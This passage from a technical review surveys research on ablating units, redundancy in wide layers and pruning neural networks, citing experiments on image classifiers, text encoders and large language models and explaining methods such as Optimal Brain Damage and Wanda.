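| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |
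| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The network could barely recognize ski resorts without these 20 units, which make up 4% of the layer, but it recognized them almost as well as before when only these units remained in the layer. The earlier layers were intact, so the experiment doesn't show that 20 units can recognize a ski resort by themselves. Results were similar for other classes. Removing a class's top 20 units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by an average of only 3.6%.

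This is strong evidence that each class depends on a small part of the layer, but that part still contains several units. Accuracy on ski resorts stayed well above chance after the four most important units for that class were removed. Several units also responded to the same visual concept, such as airplanes or heads, so units within a group may duplicate one another.

The groups of units that mattered to different classes overlapped. Units that mattered to many classes matched visible concepts better than units that mattered to one class or none. This helps explain why class selectivity predicts importance poorly. A snow detector can be easy to interpret and essential for recognizing ski resorts, but its class selectivity will be modest if it also responds to glaciers and frozen lakes.

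Bau and colleagues also removed the 20 units that best matched trees from one layer of a network that generates pictures of churches. This reduced the area covered by trees in the generated pictures by 53.3%, while buildings and other objects stayed the same. Since almost half of the tree area remained, other units must also have contributed to generating trees.

How much a class depends on single units varies with the training method. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout on half of the units in its last convolutional layer, removing any one unit from that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most. Fewer units in the layer matched visible concepts, and the network was 2% less accurate overall. Batch normalization also reduced the damage to individual classes. Both techniques therefore seem to spread information about a class over more units, but they also change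 other things about a network, so they cannot isolate the effect of selectivity.

### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, controlled selectivity directly by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = usual loss − α × mean selectivity

The researchers averaged selectivity over the units in each layer and then over the layers. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective to classify inputs. A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it.

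In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing mean selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower test accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by about 2%. A second network, similar to VGG-16, lost only about 1% when its selectivity fell tenfold. In an expanded version of the study, Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that a moderate penalty on selectivity raised an 18-layer network's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset, from 51.6% to 53.6% as mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22.

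Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, lowered accuracy, which fell to about 25% in the 18-layer network at α = 5. In the CIFAR-10 network, the reward also increased the number of dead units, which might have explained the damage. But accuracy still collapsed when the researchers repeated the experiment with an activation function that prevents units from dying.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from individual units to combinations of them, so that each unit responded to several classes while some weighted combination still singled out one. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combinations. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty increased, so the penalty did more than cause this shift. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity hardly changed, so networks still separated the classes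 clearly near the output without relying on individual units to do it.

Ablation tests whether a trained network relies on a unit, and the rest of that network learned its weights with the unit present. Penalizing selectivity during training tests whether a network can learn the task without relying on selective units. A network with a bed detector may fail on bedrooms when it loses that unit, while a network trained under the penalty may recognize bedrooms just as well through many units that each respond to several things. The penalty experiments show that a network doesn't have to be organized around selective units, but they don't show that an ordinary network would work without the ones it has. They are therefore consistent with the damage that Zhou and Bau found.

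Leavitt and Morcos consider ablation a poor test of whether a property such as selectivity matters, partly because duplication across units can hide its importance. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they recommend studying patterns of activity across many units instead. However, the selectivity penalty in their own method can change many aspects of what a network learns, so the gain on Tiny ImageNet might not come from lower selectivity itself.

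*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examined why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. The researchers followed a 50-layer network through its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell quickly in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Strongly penalizing selectivity in the early and middle layers clearly reduced accuracy if the penalty applied from the start, but had little effect if it began after the first pass. The researchers concluded that the selective units left in these layers after training are remnants of a brief period in which they helped the network to learn. They suspect that these units give later layers a crude shortcut to the answer, but they did not establish the mechanism.

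Ranadive and colleagues also deleted units cumulatively, either at random or starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, random deletion did more damage at every stage of training, although the selective units mattered more early in training than later. In the last group of layers, deleting the selective units first did more damage throughout training. These experiments measured only overall accuracy, so they do not show how much the selective units that appear to be left over from early training still matter to particular classes.

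### Selectivity and activity together

The selectivity index ignores how active a unit is, which turns out to be a serious omission. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) took four networks trained on ImageNet and sorted the units in each layer by how much more active they were for a chosen class than for others, and by how active they were on average. They divided the units into 16 equal groups and removed one group at a time. They measured the damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

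In all four networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. Units that were selective but less active usually mattered much less. Averaging over all selective units therefore mixes strong effects with weak ones, which Hayne and colleagues suggest may be why Zhou found only a weak relationship. The effect also varied greatly between classes. Removing the most selective and active group from one layer of AlexNet lowered bookcases by nearly 300 places in rank, while juncos, a kind of bird, never fell by more than 60.

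Hayne and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify a class from the activations of each group of units. The probes did well both with selective units that preferred the class and with those that preferred other classes. But removing the units that preferred other classes didn't affect the network's ability to recognize the class. A unit can therefore carry information about a class that the network doesn't use to recognize that class.

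A similar gap between selectivity and importance appeared in a network that reconstructs images. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 units that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy image noise. Restoring only those units did not improve the reconstruction.

Other recent experiments have found selective units that matter to the outputs they seem connected with. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of an audio model, disabling 22 units shared by the "angry" and "happy" classes reduced accuracy on those two emotions and had little effect on the other classes. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing face-selective units impaired face recognition, and stimulating 15% of them made the model report a face for nearly every input. However, that model groups its face-selective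 units in one region, so its results may not apply to networks without this organization.

Earlier evidence from language models was mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite one experiment in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing others, and another in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" had unclear effects. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) found that the effect of disabling units depended heavily on how they were chosen. It scored each unit's impact on examples from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, and on random text. Disabling the 28 units whose impact differed most between the two reduced performance by 17.8%. Disabling 28 units with a high average impact, or 28 random ones, made almost no difference. The model had more than 400,000 units, so random deletion would almost never have found the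 important ones.

Ablation can cause damage that is specific to one part of a task. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) tested a transformer that solves number puzzles on 1,000 positions in which two empty cells each had only one possible digit. The model normally divided its probability about equally between these two moves. Fixing the unit or units associated with one of the cells at their average activation lowered the probability of filling that cell correctly by 0.59. Most of the lost probability moved to the other correct move, so a test that accepted either move might have recorded no damage.

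## Duplicate information in wide layers

Most of the experiments so far removed units and looked for damage. Researchers have also kept a random fraction of one layer, discarded the rest, and tested how much that fraction can still do. If almost any tenth of a layer works nearly as well as the whole, many different groups of units must each hold the information the task needs.

### Random subsets of a final layer

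In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues tested for duplicate information in 30 image networks pretrained on ImageNet. They ran images from other datasets through each network without changing its weights, and recorded the activations in the last layer before the output. They then trained a linear probe to sort the images into the new categories using only a random subset of that layer's units, and compared it with a probe trained on the whole layer. They repeated the test with five random subsets of each size.

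The probe used 20% of the 2,048 units in a layer of ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and came within 5% of the whole layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. It did almost equally well with different random selections of the same size, so the useful information wasn't confined to a special group of units.

To compare networks, Nanda and colleagues defined

redundancy = 1 − f/n

where n is the number of units in the layer and f is the smallest number of randomly chosen units that reaches, on average, a set share of the whole layer's accuracy. With that share at 90%, the probes needed these fractions of the layer:

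| Network | Units in layer | CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | Pets (37) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 (a transformer) | 384 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Wide ResNet50 | 2,048 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

This standard is generous. A probe on ResNet50's full layer classifies about 89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a subset can meet the standard with 80% accuracy while making nearly twice as many errors. The loss also varies by class. Using only 20% of the units lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, but accuracy fell from 80% to 69% on cats and only from 93% to 90% on trucks.

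Tasks with more categories generally needed more units. For CIFAR-10, the fractions in the table all correspond to between 100 and 205 units, even though the widest layer is more than ten times as wide as the narrowest. This suggests that an easy task needs a fairly fixed number of units and that extra width is mostly redundant. Results from versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers are consistent with this. Redundancy decreased as the layer shrank, and with only eight units the probe needed about 90% of them.

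Networks also had more redundancy if they were trained on a larger image collection, or on images altered to cause misclassification. Dropout at rates from 10% to 80% made almost no difference, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the redundancy.

Part of the explanation is that the activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by how much of the variation each accounts for. A probe trained on a random selection of more than about 20% of the layer's units performed about as well as one trained on the same number of top-ranked directions. Probes trained on random mixtures of all the units did worse than those trained on the same number of single units, so the method used to shrink the layer matters.

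### Spare units and copied units

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of spare unit and measures them separately. Units are prunable if the network computes nearly the same function without them, and redundant if their activations are a weighted sum of the activations of other units in the layer, the simplest case being an exact copy.

A unit can have either property without the other. Take a unit with an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, which contributes 6 to a score. If we add an unrelated unit with an outgoing weight of 0, the new unit is prunable but not redundant. If we add an exact copy instead and set the two outgoing weights to 51.5 and −48.5, the total is still

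2 × 51.5 − 2 × 48.5 = 6

but deleting the copy changes it to 103. The two units carry identical information, and the network can't do without either of them.

To measure prunability, Casper and colleagues deleted random units and counted how many they could remove before the network changed its answer on 20% of test images. The 20% includes changes that offset each other and so don't affect accuracy, as do the flips that Dutta and colleagues counted. To measure redundancy, they used principal component analysis to find how many directions account for 95% of the variation in a layer's activations. If a layer of 512 units needs only 100 directions, 412 of its units count as redundant.

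They then trained networks at widths from one quarter to four times the usual size. In all but two sets of networks, doubling the width more than doubled the numbers of both prunable and redundant units. The number of other units also grew, but more slowly. The size of the random starting weights partly determined which kind of spare unit became common, with some AlexNets developing more prunable units and others more redundant ones. Redundant units also multiplied in networks trained on random labels, so their presence does not show that a network has learned anything general.

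A prunable unit can still contribute to the network's output, though. If 20 identical units contribute equally to a total, deleting any one changes that total by only 5%, so each may look prunable while the network uses all 20.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found evidence that wide layers hold duplicate information. They kept a random group of units in a network's last hidden layer, set the others to zero and measured accuracy without retraining. The networks still classified nearly all their training images correctly with about 50 of 512 units for telling odd MNIST digits from even ones, about 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 and about 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100. The layers therefore had room for roughly ten, five and five such groups.

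The researchers call these groups clones. A linear formula could reconstruct the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly from those of any one clone, and the small remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. Each clone therefore behaves like a separate measurement of the same features, with its own random noise.

Averaging such measurements makes them more accurate. Let each of k copies carry the signal s plus independent noise with variance σ². Their mean is

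s + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_k)/k

Variances of independent quantities add up to kσ², and dividing a quantity by k divides its variance by k², so the variance of the mean is

kσ²/k² = σ²/k

The typical error is the square root of this variance, σ/√k. With 16 copies it is 0.25σ. Deleting eight of them raises it to 0.35σ, and deleting twelve raises it to 0.5σ. All 16 copies reduce the error, but the network can lose most of them before the noise becomes large enough to change many answers.

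The noise has to be independent for averaging to work. If the noise in every pair of copies has correlation ρ, the mean of k copies has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), where σ² is the noise variance of a single copy. This never falls below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand copies would still leave about half the variance of a single copy.

Doimo and colleagues took the test error of 20 wide networks averaged together as the best achievable, and measured how much higher each random group's error was. Above the minimum clone size, this gap was also proportional to one over the square root of the number of units kept, so keeping a quarter of the units doubled it. Setting units to zero also shrinks the scores, but roughly equally for all classes, so the top answer usually stays the same.

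Clones appeared only when the network fit its training images perfectly and was trained with weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero. A CIFAR-10 network of the same width trained without weight decay had no clones. ResNet50 on ImageNet had none either, even with 8,192 units in its final layer. At that width it still got about 8% of its training images wrong, and half of the layer's units weren't enough to reconstruct the rest.

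Casper and colleagues, by contrast, found that weight decay had only a modest effect on redundancy. Their measure is less strict, because many units can be weighted sums of others even when random groups of units aren't interchangeable. The ImageNet result is also compatible with the finding that a tenth of ResNet50's final layer is enough for CIFAR-10. Sorting pictures into ten categories requires only a little of what an ImageNet network has learned, and training a new probe can fit the best weights to whichever units it receives.

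### Information present and information used

If a probe succeeds on a random subset of units, the information is present in that subset. As with the units that Hayne and colleagues probed, this doesn't show that the network uses the information or would work with only that subset. In the example with weights of 51.5 and −48.5, a new probe could succeed with either unit alone, but the network would fail if it lost one. The clone experiments avoid this problem because they leave the network's own output weights in place.

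Researchers often try to show that a network uses some information by finding the direction a probe reads and deleting it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this can mislead, because the same information may also be available in other directions. Jiang studied small sequence models, including transformers, that tracked properties such as bracket depth or whether a string contained an odd number of ones. After the probe's direction was deleted, a new probe trained on what remained was about as accurate as the original in every case tested.

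Deleting one direction reduced a transformer's own accuracy on the bracket task by close to a third, while such deletions reduced the models' accuracy on the odd-or-even task by at most 5%. Neither result shows whether the model needs the information, because it was still present after the deletion. For example, when two coordinates store the same value, deleting one makes the model fail only if later layers read that one.

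Jiang therefore deleted directions one at a time, training a new probe each time, until probes could no longer detect the information or the number of deletions reached a limit. On the odd-or-even task, Pythia-160M, a small pretrained transformer, lost 71% of its accuracy above chance. It lost only 2.4% when Jiang deleted the same number of random directions, 256 out of 768. So the model did depend on the information, even though deleting a single direction had made it look unnecessary.

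Most of these deletions in pretrained models were incomplete, since probes could still recover some of the information when the limit was reached. The method also applies only to information that a linear probe can read. In one small network, deletion reduced probe accuracy to chance but didn't affect the network's answers. Another way to test what a network uses is to keep a small group of units and ablate the others, as in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026).

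### Language models

Random deletion is often harmless in transformers that process text, but its effect depends heavily on the task. The same random deletion reduced Pythia-160M's performance by 2.4% on the odd-or-even task and by 42% on the bracket task.

The most consistent evidence of redundancy comes from text encoders, which turn a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) deleted a random half of the numbers in embeddings from six encoders. Classification performance fell by 2% to 5%. Performance at retrieving relevant documents fell by less than 6% for five encoders and by 13% for the sixth.

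Copying doesn't seem to explain this. As Takeshita and colleagues trained an encoder, the correlations between its dimensions (the positions in the list) weakened, but halving the embeddings did no more harm than before. They suggest instead that many dimensions are harmful, so random deletion removes bad ones along with good ones. In one encoder, 430 of the 1,024 dimensions each improved the average classification score when deleted alone, but only by a few ten-thousandths, and many of these gains could be noise. They also point out that over 20% of another encoder's dimensions were harmful on five of 13 datasets. Random variation would produce about the same percentage if each dimension had a 40% chance of looking harmful on each dataset.

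Encoders usually compare two passages by multiplying their embeddings number by number and adding up the products, which suggests a simpler explanation for retrieval. A random half of the products adds up to roughly half the total for every document, so the ranking changes little. This is also averaging, but over many different contributions instead of copies.

Other studies of text models give weaker evidence because they kept chosen dimensions. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports that the best two dimensions in the final layer of BERT, an older language model, performed nearly as well as the full layer on every task but one. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two encoders lost little classification accuracy with only eight dimensions, while another lost about 13 points with 128. Some recent encoders are trained so that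 the first part of the embedding works by itself, as *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) explains, so keeping that part gives little evidence about redundancy that arises without such training.

Inside language models, extra width also seems to go mostly to minor directions. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained models with 70 to 250 million weights and varied the width of their feed-forward layers, the layers of ordinary units. They estimated the number of dominant directions with the formula

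(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one direction. Four directions with equal variance count as 4, but if one has a variance of 97 and the other three have 1 each, the count is only 1.06. Doubling a layer's width multiplied this count by about 1.3 to 1.5, although the trend was noisy. A measure more sensitive to minor directions roughly doubled. A direction with little variance can still matter to the output, however, so these counts don't show how much of the layer the model could lose.

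Takeshita and colleagues tested this more directly in two large language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Without retraining the models, they deleted either the first or the last half of the final activations, just before the models produced each word.

| Test | Llama, intact | Llama, halved | Qwen, intact | Qwen, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 68.1% | 58.0–58.6% | 71.8% | 70.9% |
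| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a text) | 51.9% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 76.4% | 0.9–1.4% | 76.6% | 1.1–4.5% |

Qwen's exam score is good evidence of redundancy, but the SQuAD scores are not. About half of SQuAD's questions have no answer, and all four halved versions scored exactly 50.07%, which is what a model would get by declining every question. Both models failed almost completely on the word problems. A likely reason is that a word problem requires a long series of correct words, while each exam question requires one choice among a few options. A model that gets each of 100 essential words right 99% of the time completes the whole series 37% of the time, but at 95% per word it does so less than 1% of the time.

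## Pruning most of the weights

Halving the final activations of two language models left them almost unable to solve word problems. Yet similar models can lose half their weights and still answer most test questions as well as before, and image classifiers can lose over 90% if engineers retrain them. This is partly because pruning usually removes individual weights instead of whole units, and because engineers choose the weights that seem to matter least.

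### How pruning methods choose weights

Removing each weight in turn and measuring the damage would take far too long in a large network, so pruning methods estimate the damage. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated it from the shape of the loss. If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss changes by approximately

Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

where the last sum covers pairs of different weights. Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss as wᵢ changes, hᵢᵢ is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes, and hᵢⱼ measures how changing one weight alters the slope for another. At the end of training the slopes are close to zero, so the first sum disappears. Le Cun and his co-authors also dropped the last sum, because even their small network had about 6.5 million values of h. Removing a weight changes it by −w, so the estimated damage from removing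 it is half the curvature times the squared weight:

damage = ½hw²

Dropping the last sum means assuming that the damage from several removals adds up, which is false when weights have overlapping functions. Suppose two weights of 1 read identical inputs, and the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Removing either weight raises the loss from 0 to ½, as the formula predicts. Removing both raises it to 2, whereas the formula predicts 1.

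Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights. The loss matched the predictions until the researchers had removed about 800 weights, or 30%, and then rose faster than predicted. They attributed this partly to the neglected interactions and partly to the approximation being less accurate for the larger weights removed later. Their method did less damage than removing the smallest weights first, and random removal did so much damage that its curve would not fit on the same graph.

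*Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993) introduced a successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, which took the interactions into account. According to the paper, removing the smallest weights often removes the wrong ones, because a small weight can be necessary. This approach, known as magnitude pruning, became the standard method anyway because it requires little more than sorting the weights.

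Magnitude pruning works poorly in large language models, where a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight that reads one of these can contribute more than a large weight that reads an ordinary activation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed a method called Wanda, which scores each weight by

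score = |w| × ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the norm of the weight's input, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values over some sample text. A weight of 0.1 whose input has a norm of 50 scores 5, while a weight of 1 whose input has a norm of 2 scores 2. If one of them has to go, magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.1 and Wanda removes the weight of 1.

Removing a weight changes its unit's total by wx at each position in the text, and the squares of these changes add up to w²‖x‖², the square of Wanda's score. Optimal Brain Damage gives the same result if we replace the network's loss with the squared change in one unit's total. Wanda therefore ignores interactions between weights, as Optimal Brain Damage does. It also doesn't measure how much a change in a unit's total affects the model's answers.

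Wanda works much better than magnitude pruning. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.26 with Wanda and to 17.29 with magnitude pruning.

### Pruning with and without retraining

The most impressive pruning results come from networks that were retrained afterwards. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) reduced AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, without increasing errors on ImageNet. They removed weights below a threshold, retrained the rest, and repeated the process.

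Without retraining, AlexNet kept its accuracy when about half its weights were removed, and its accuracy began to fall when about a third remained. The ninefold reduction achieved with retraining is weaker evidence about the original network, because the surviving weights could take on new functions during the 173 hours of retraining, compared with 75 hours for the original training.

Some of the removed weights had probably done little before pruning. In a fully connected network that classified handwritten digits, Han and colleagues kept only 8% of the first layer's weights, and most of these connected to the center of the image, where the digits are. The weights connected to the blank margins were idle rather than backups for other weights. Pruning was also uneven in AlexNet. Its three fully connected layers held about 96% of its weights, and the two largest kept only 9% of theirs, while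 the first convolutional layer kept 84%.

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of recovery through retraining. They trained an 8-billion-weight language model on 200 billion tokens (words or word fragments), then removed about half its weights by cutting out whole units and channels. Perplexity rose from 9.0 to 36,761, and average accuracy on eight tests fell from 68.6% to 33.5%, about chance level. After retraining on another 50 billion tokens, the model had a perplexity of 9.01 and an accuracy of 66.3%. The final figures alone would not show how much the original model relied on the missing parts.

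Xu and colleagues also trained new networks of the smaller size from random weights. With all 250 billion tokens, a new network slightly outperformed the retrained one, reaching a perplexity of 8.69 and an accuracy of 67.5%. With only 50 billion tokens, it reached 11.17 and 59.9%. The damaged model therefore still contained something useful, although it needed retraining to use it.

The inherited weights seemed to help more when Xu and colleagues pruned individual weights with Wanda. After retraining, the pruned model averaged 68.1%, compared with 67.2% for a new network with the same sparsity trained on all 250 billion tokens. But this advantage was small and varied between tests. The next section covers retraining from the surviving weights' original values, which tests more directly what a sparse network can learn by itself.

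### How much language models tolerate

In *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave an influential early estimate for transformers. They found that language and vision models could lose the smallest 30% to 50% of their weights without a significant drop in performance, but that performance fell sharply when more were removed. They described this as pruning in one shot without retraining, because they chose which weights to remove in a single step. However, they then trained the remaining weights on each test task, so for most of their models the estimate doesn't show how well the original weights perform without further training. The exception was an experiment with the language model Vicuna-7B, which showed a similar pattern without this training.

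How much pruning a model tolerated before its performance fell depended on the task, and Jaiswal and colleagues found that larger models did not necessarily tolerate more. BERT could lose about 60% of its weights before performance dropped sharply, while OPT-1.3B, which has about ten times as many weights, could not lose more than 40% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Sun and colleagues did find that larger versions of LLaMA 2 lost less accuracy when pruned without further training. Removing half the weights with Wanda lowered average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points in the 7-billion-weight version, 2.2 points in the 13-billion version and less than 0.1 points in the 70-billion version. The two findings may differ because Jaiswal's group compared models from different families and trained them after pruning.

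The limit for pruning in one shot has moved little since. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, describe one-shot methods as robust at 50% to 60% sparsity and much worse beyond that. They compared several methods on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2, which has a perplexity of 5.47 when intact:

| Method | Perplexity at 70% sparsity | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
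| Magnitude pruning, one shot | 50,000 | 110,000 | 48,000 |
| Wanda, one shot | 77 | 2,226 | 6,477 |
| SparseGPT, one shot | 28 | 119 | 1,369 |
| ALPS, one shot | 19 | 48 | 232 |
| Gradual pruning with training | 11 | 14 | 21 |

SparseGPT doesn't retrain the model, but it adjusts the surviving weights to keep each layer's output close to the original. *ROSE* (2026) attributes SparseGPT's advantage at high sparsity to these adjustments. Sun and colleagues found that adding such adjustments to Wanda didn't help at 50% sparsity but reduced LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7 at 70%. A good result from an adjusted model at that sparsity would therefore exaggerate how well the surviving weights work at their original values.

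Gradual pruning with training gives much lower perplexity, but this can be deceptive too. At 90% sparsity, the gradually pruned model had a perplexity of only 21, but it had lost most of the ability measured by seven tests. Its average accuracy was 38.8%, compared with 60.2% for the intact model and 32% to 33% for the models that had collapsed completely. More training narrows the gap in perplexity further. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a perplexity of 13.48 for the same model at 95% sparsity after gradual pruning and training on 524 million tokens, compared with 5,619 after one-shot pruning with SparseGPT.

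Newer models don't clearly tolerate pruning better. When Xu and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights from Llama 3.1 8B without retraining, perplexity rose from 5.8 to 9.3 and average accuracy fell from 74.0% to 67.0%. This 7-point loss is twice the one Sun and colleagues found for LLaMA 2 7B, although the two studies used different sets of tests.

All these figures depend on which weights are removed. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) removed about 1,500 weights from a 3-billion-weight Llama model, and its scores fell close to zero on most tests. A later section examines this kind of failure.

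### Damage that average scores hide

When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of the 70-billion-weight LLaMA 2, its average accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed, falling from 67.08% to 67.03%. But the model became noticeably less certain of the correct next token, as its perplexity rose from 3.12 to 3.98. One divided by the perplexity is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next token, so this probability fell from 32% to 25%.

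Overall accuracy can also hide pruning's effects on individual images and classes. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) looked for images that pruned and unpruned networks classified differently. These images tended to have wrong labels, poor quality or several objects, and people found them harder to classify. Pruning also reduced accuracy much more for some classes than for others.

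Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated this kind of test on text with BERT and an older type of language network. For each pruning method and level of sparsity, they trained 30 pruned networks and compared their most common answer with that of 30 unpruned ones, which makes a disagreement less likely to reflect random variation between training runs. When they removed half of BERT's weights by magnitude and retrained it, the most common answer changed for 10% of film reviews and 6% of sentence pairs. At 20% sparsity, it changed for 3% of each.

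The pruned networks lost much more accuracy on these examples than on the dataset as a whole. This is partly true by definition, because if two networks give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one must be wrong. The examples also tended to be longer and to contain harder words, which doesn't follow from the definition. In two collections of documents with many categories, the disagreements affected common and rare categories alike, except for the most common one.

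Tropeano and colleagues argue that pruning hurts the examples that matter most for learning, because it changed BERT's answers on as many as 80% to 100% of the most influential training examples. However, they measure influence by the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the right answer during training. This may mostly identify examples that are hard to learn, and we would expect pruning to change the answers to those most easily.

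Pruning can also harm performance on some tasks much more than on others. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model after a method called SliceGPT removed 20% of it. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 64.4% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense where guessing would score 50%, and from 60.5% to 46.5% on the MMLU exam, where guessing would score 25%. The model therefore lost about 17% of its advantage over guessing on WinoGrande and 39% on MMLU.

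Models that reason at length before answering have more opportunities to go wrong. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes a pruned model that lost only 1.9 points on GSM8K word problems but 14 points on AIME, a mathematics competition. Even on GSM8K, its average reasoning length rose from 386 to 799 tokens, extra work that the small loss of accuracy doesn't reflect. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) found that heavy pruning could even make a model slower to use, because its reasoning became so much longer.

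Pruning can leave a model unable to finish reasoning about some problems. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) tested pruned versions of a model on hard mathematics problems that the intact model had solved. Accuracy was 89% at 10% sparsity and 68% at 50%. At 50% sparsity, 19% of attempts never finished reasoning and 13% finished with a wrong answer. On programming problems, accuracy fell from 81% at 10% sparsity to 38% at 50%. Some of the losses at 10% may be due to chance, because even the intact model might fail on a second attempt at problems it had solved once, but this can't explain why the losses were so much larger at 50%.

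The text that researchers use to score a network's parts also affects which parts seem dispensable. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compared ranking attention heads by their importance to a model's final answers with ranking them by their importance to the reasoning before those answers. In two models with 1.5 billion weights, pruning by importance to the final answers lowered accuracy by about 28 and 32 points more than pruning by importance to the reasoning. Perplexity did not reliably reflect the loss of accuracy.

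Perplexity can rank the damage in the wrong order. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 and tested whether it could choose which of two names should complete a sentence. Removing 30% of the ordinary units by magnitude left in place all 26 attention heads that normally perform this task. But the heads that usually favor the correct name now favored the wrong one, and accuracy fell to 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model's perplexity was 74.6, which looks much better than the 140.1 from removing random attention heads. Checking which heads had survived would also have missed the problem, because only their effects had changed.

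### Weights, units and layers

Pruning can remove most of a network's weights without removing any units. Wanda removes the same share of incoming weights from every unit, so at 90% sparsity a unit with 4,096 inputs still has about 410. It keeps the inputs that contribute most to the unit's total, so the unit may still respond similarly. Other methods can leave a unit with no incoming or no outgoing weights. Han and colleagues also removed such units, since they no longer affected the network's output.

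Percentages of weights and percentages of units are therefore not comparable. If m units feed into n units, there are m × n weights between them. Removing a fraction s of the units on both sides leaves

(1 − s)² × m × n

weights. Removing half of the units on each side thus removes three quarters of the weights between them, and removing 29% is enough to remove half.

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of removing about half of Llama 3.1 8B. To do this by width, they removed a quarter of the channels that carry information between layers and 36% of the units in each feed-forward layer. This left 0.75 × 0.64 = 48% of the feed-forward weights. They did not retrain any of the models in this comparison:

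| What they removed | Perplexity | Average accuracy on eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8 | 74.0% |
| Individual weights, half of those feeding each unit | 9.3 | 67.0% |
| Individual weights, two from every group of four | 21.6 | 55.3% |
| Units and channels | 182 | 37.9% |
| Half of the layers | 600 | 35.4% |

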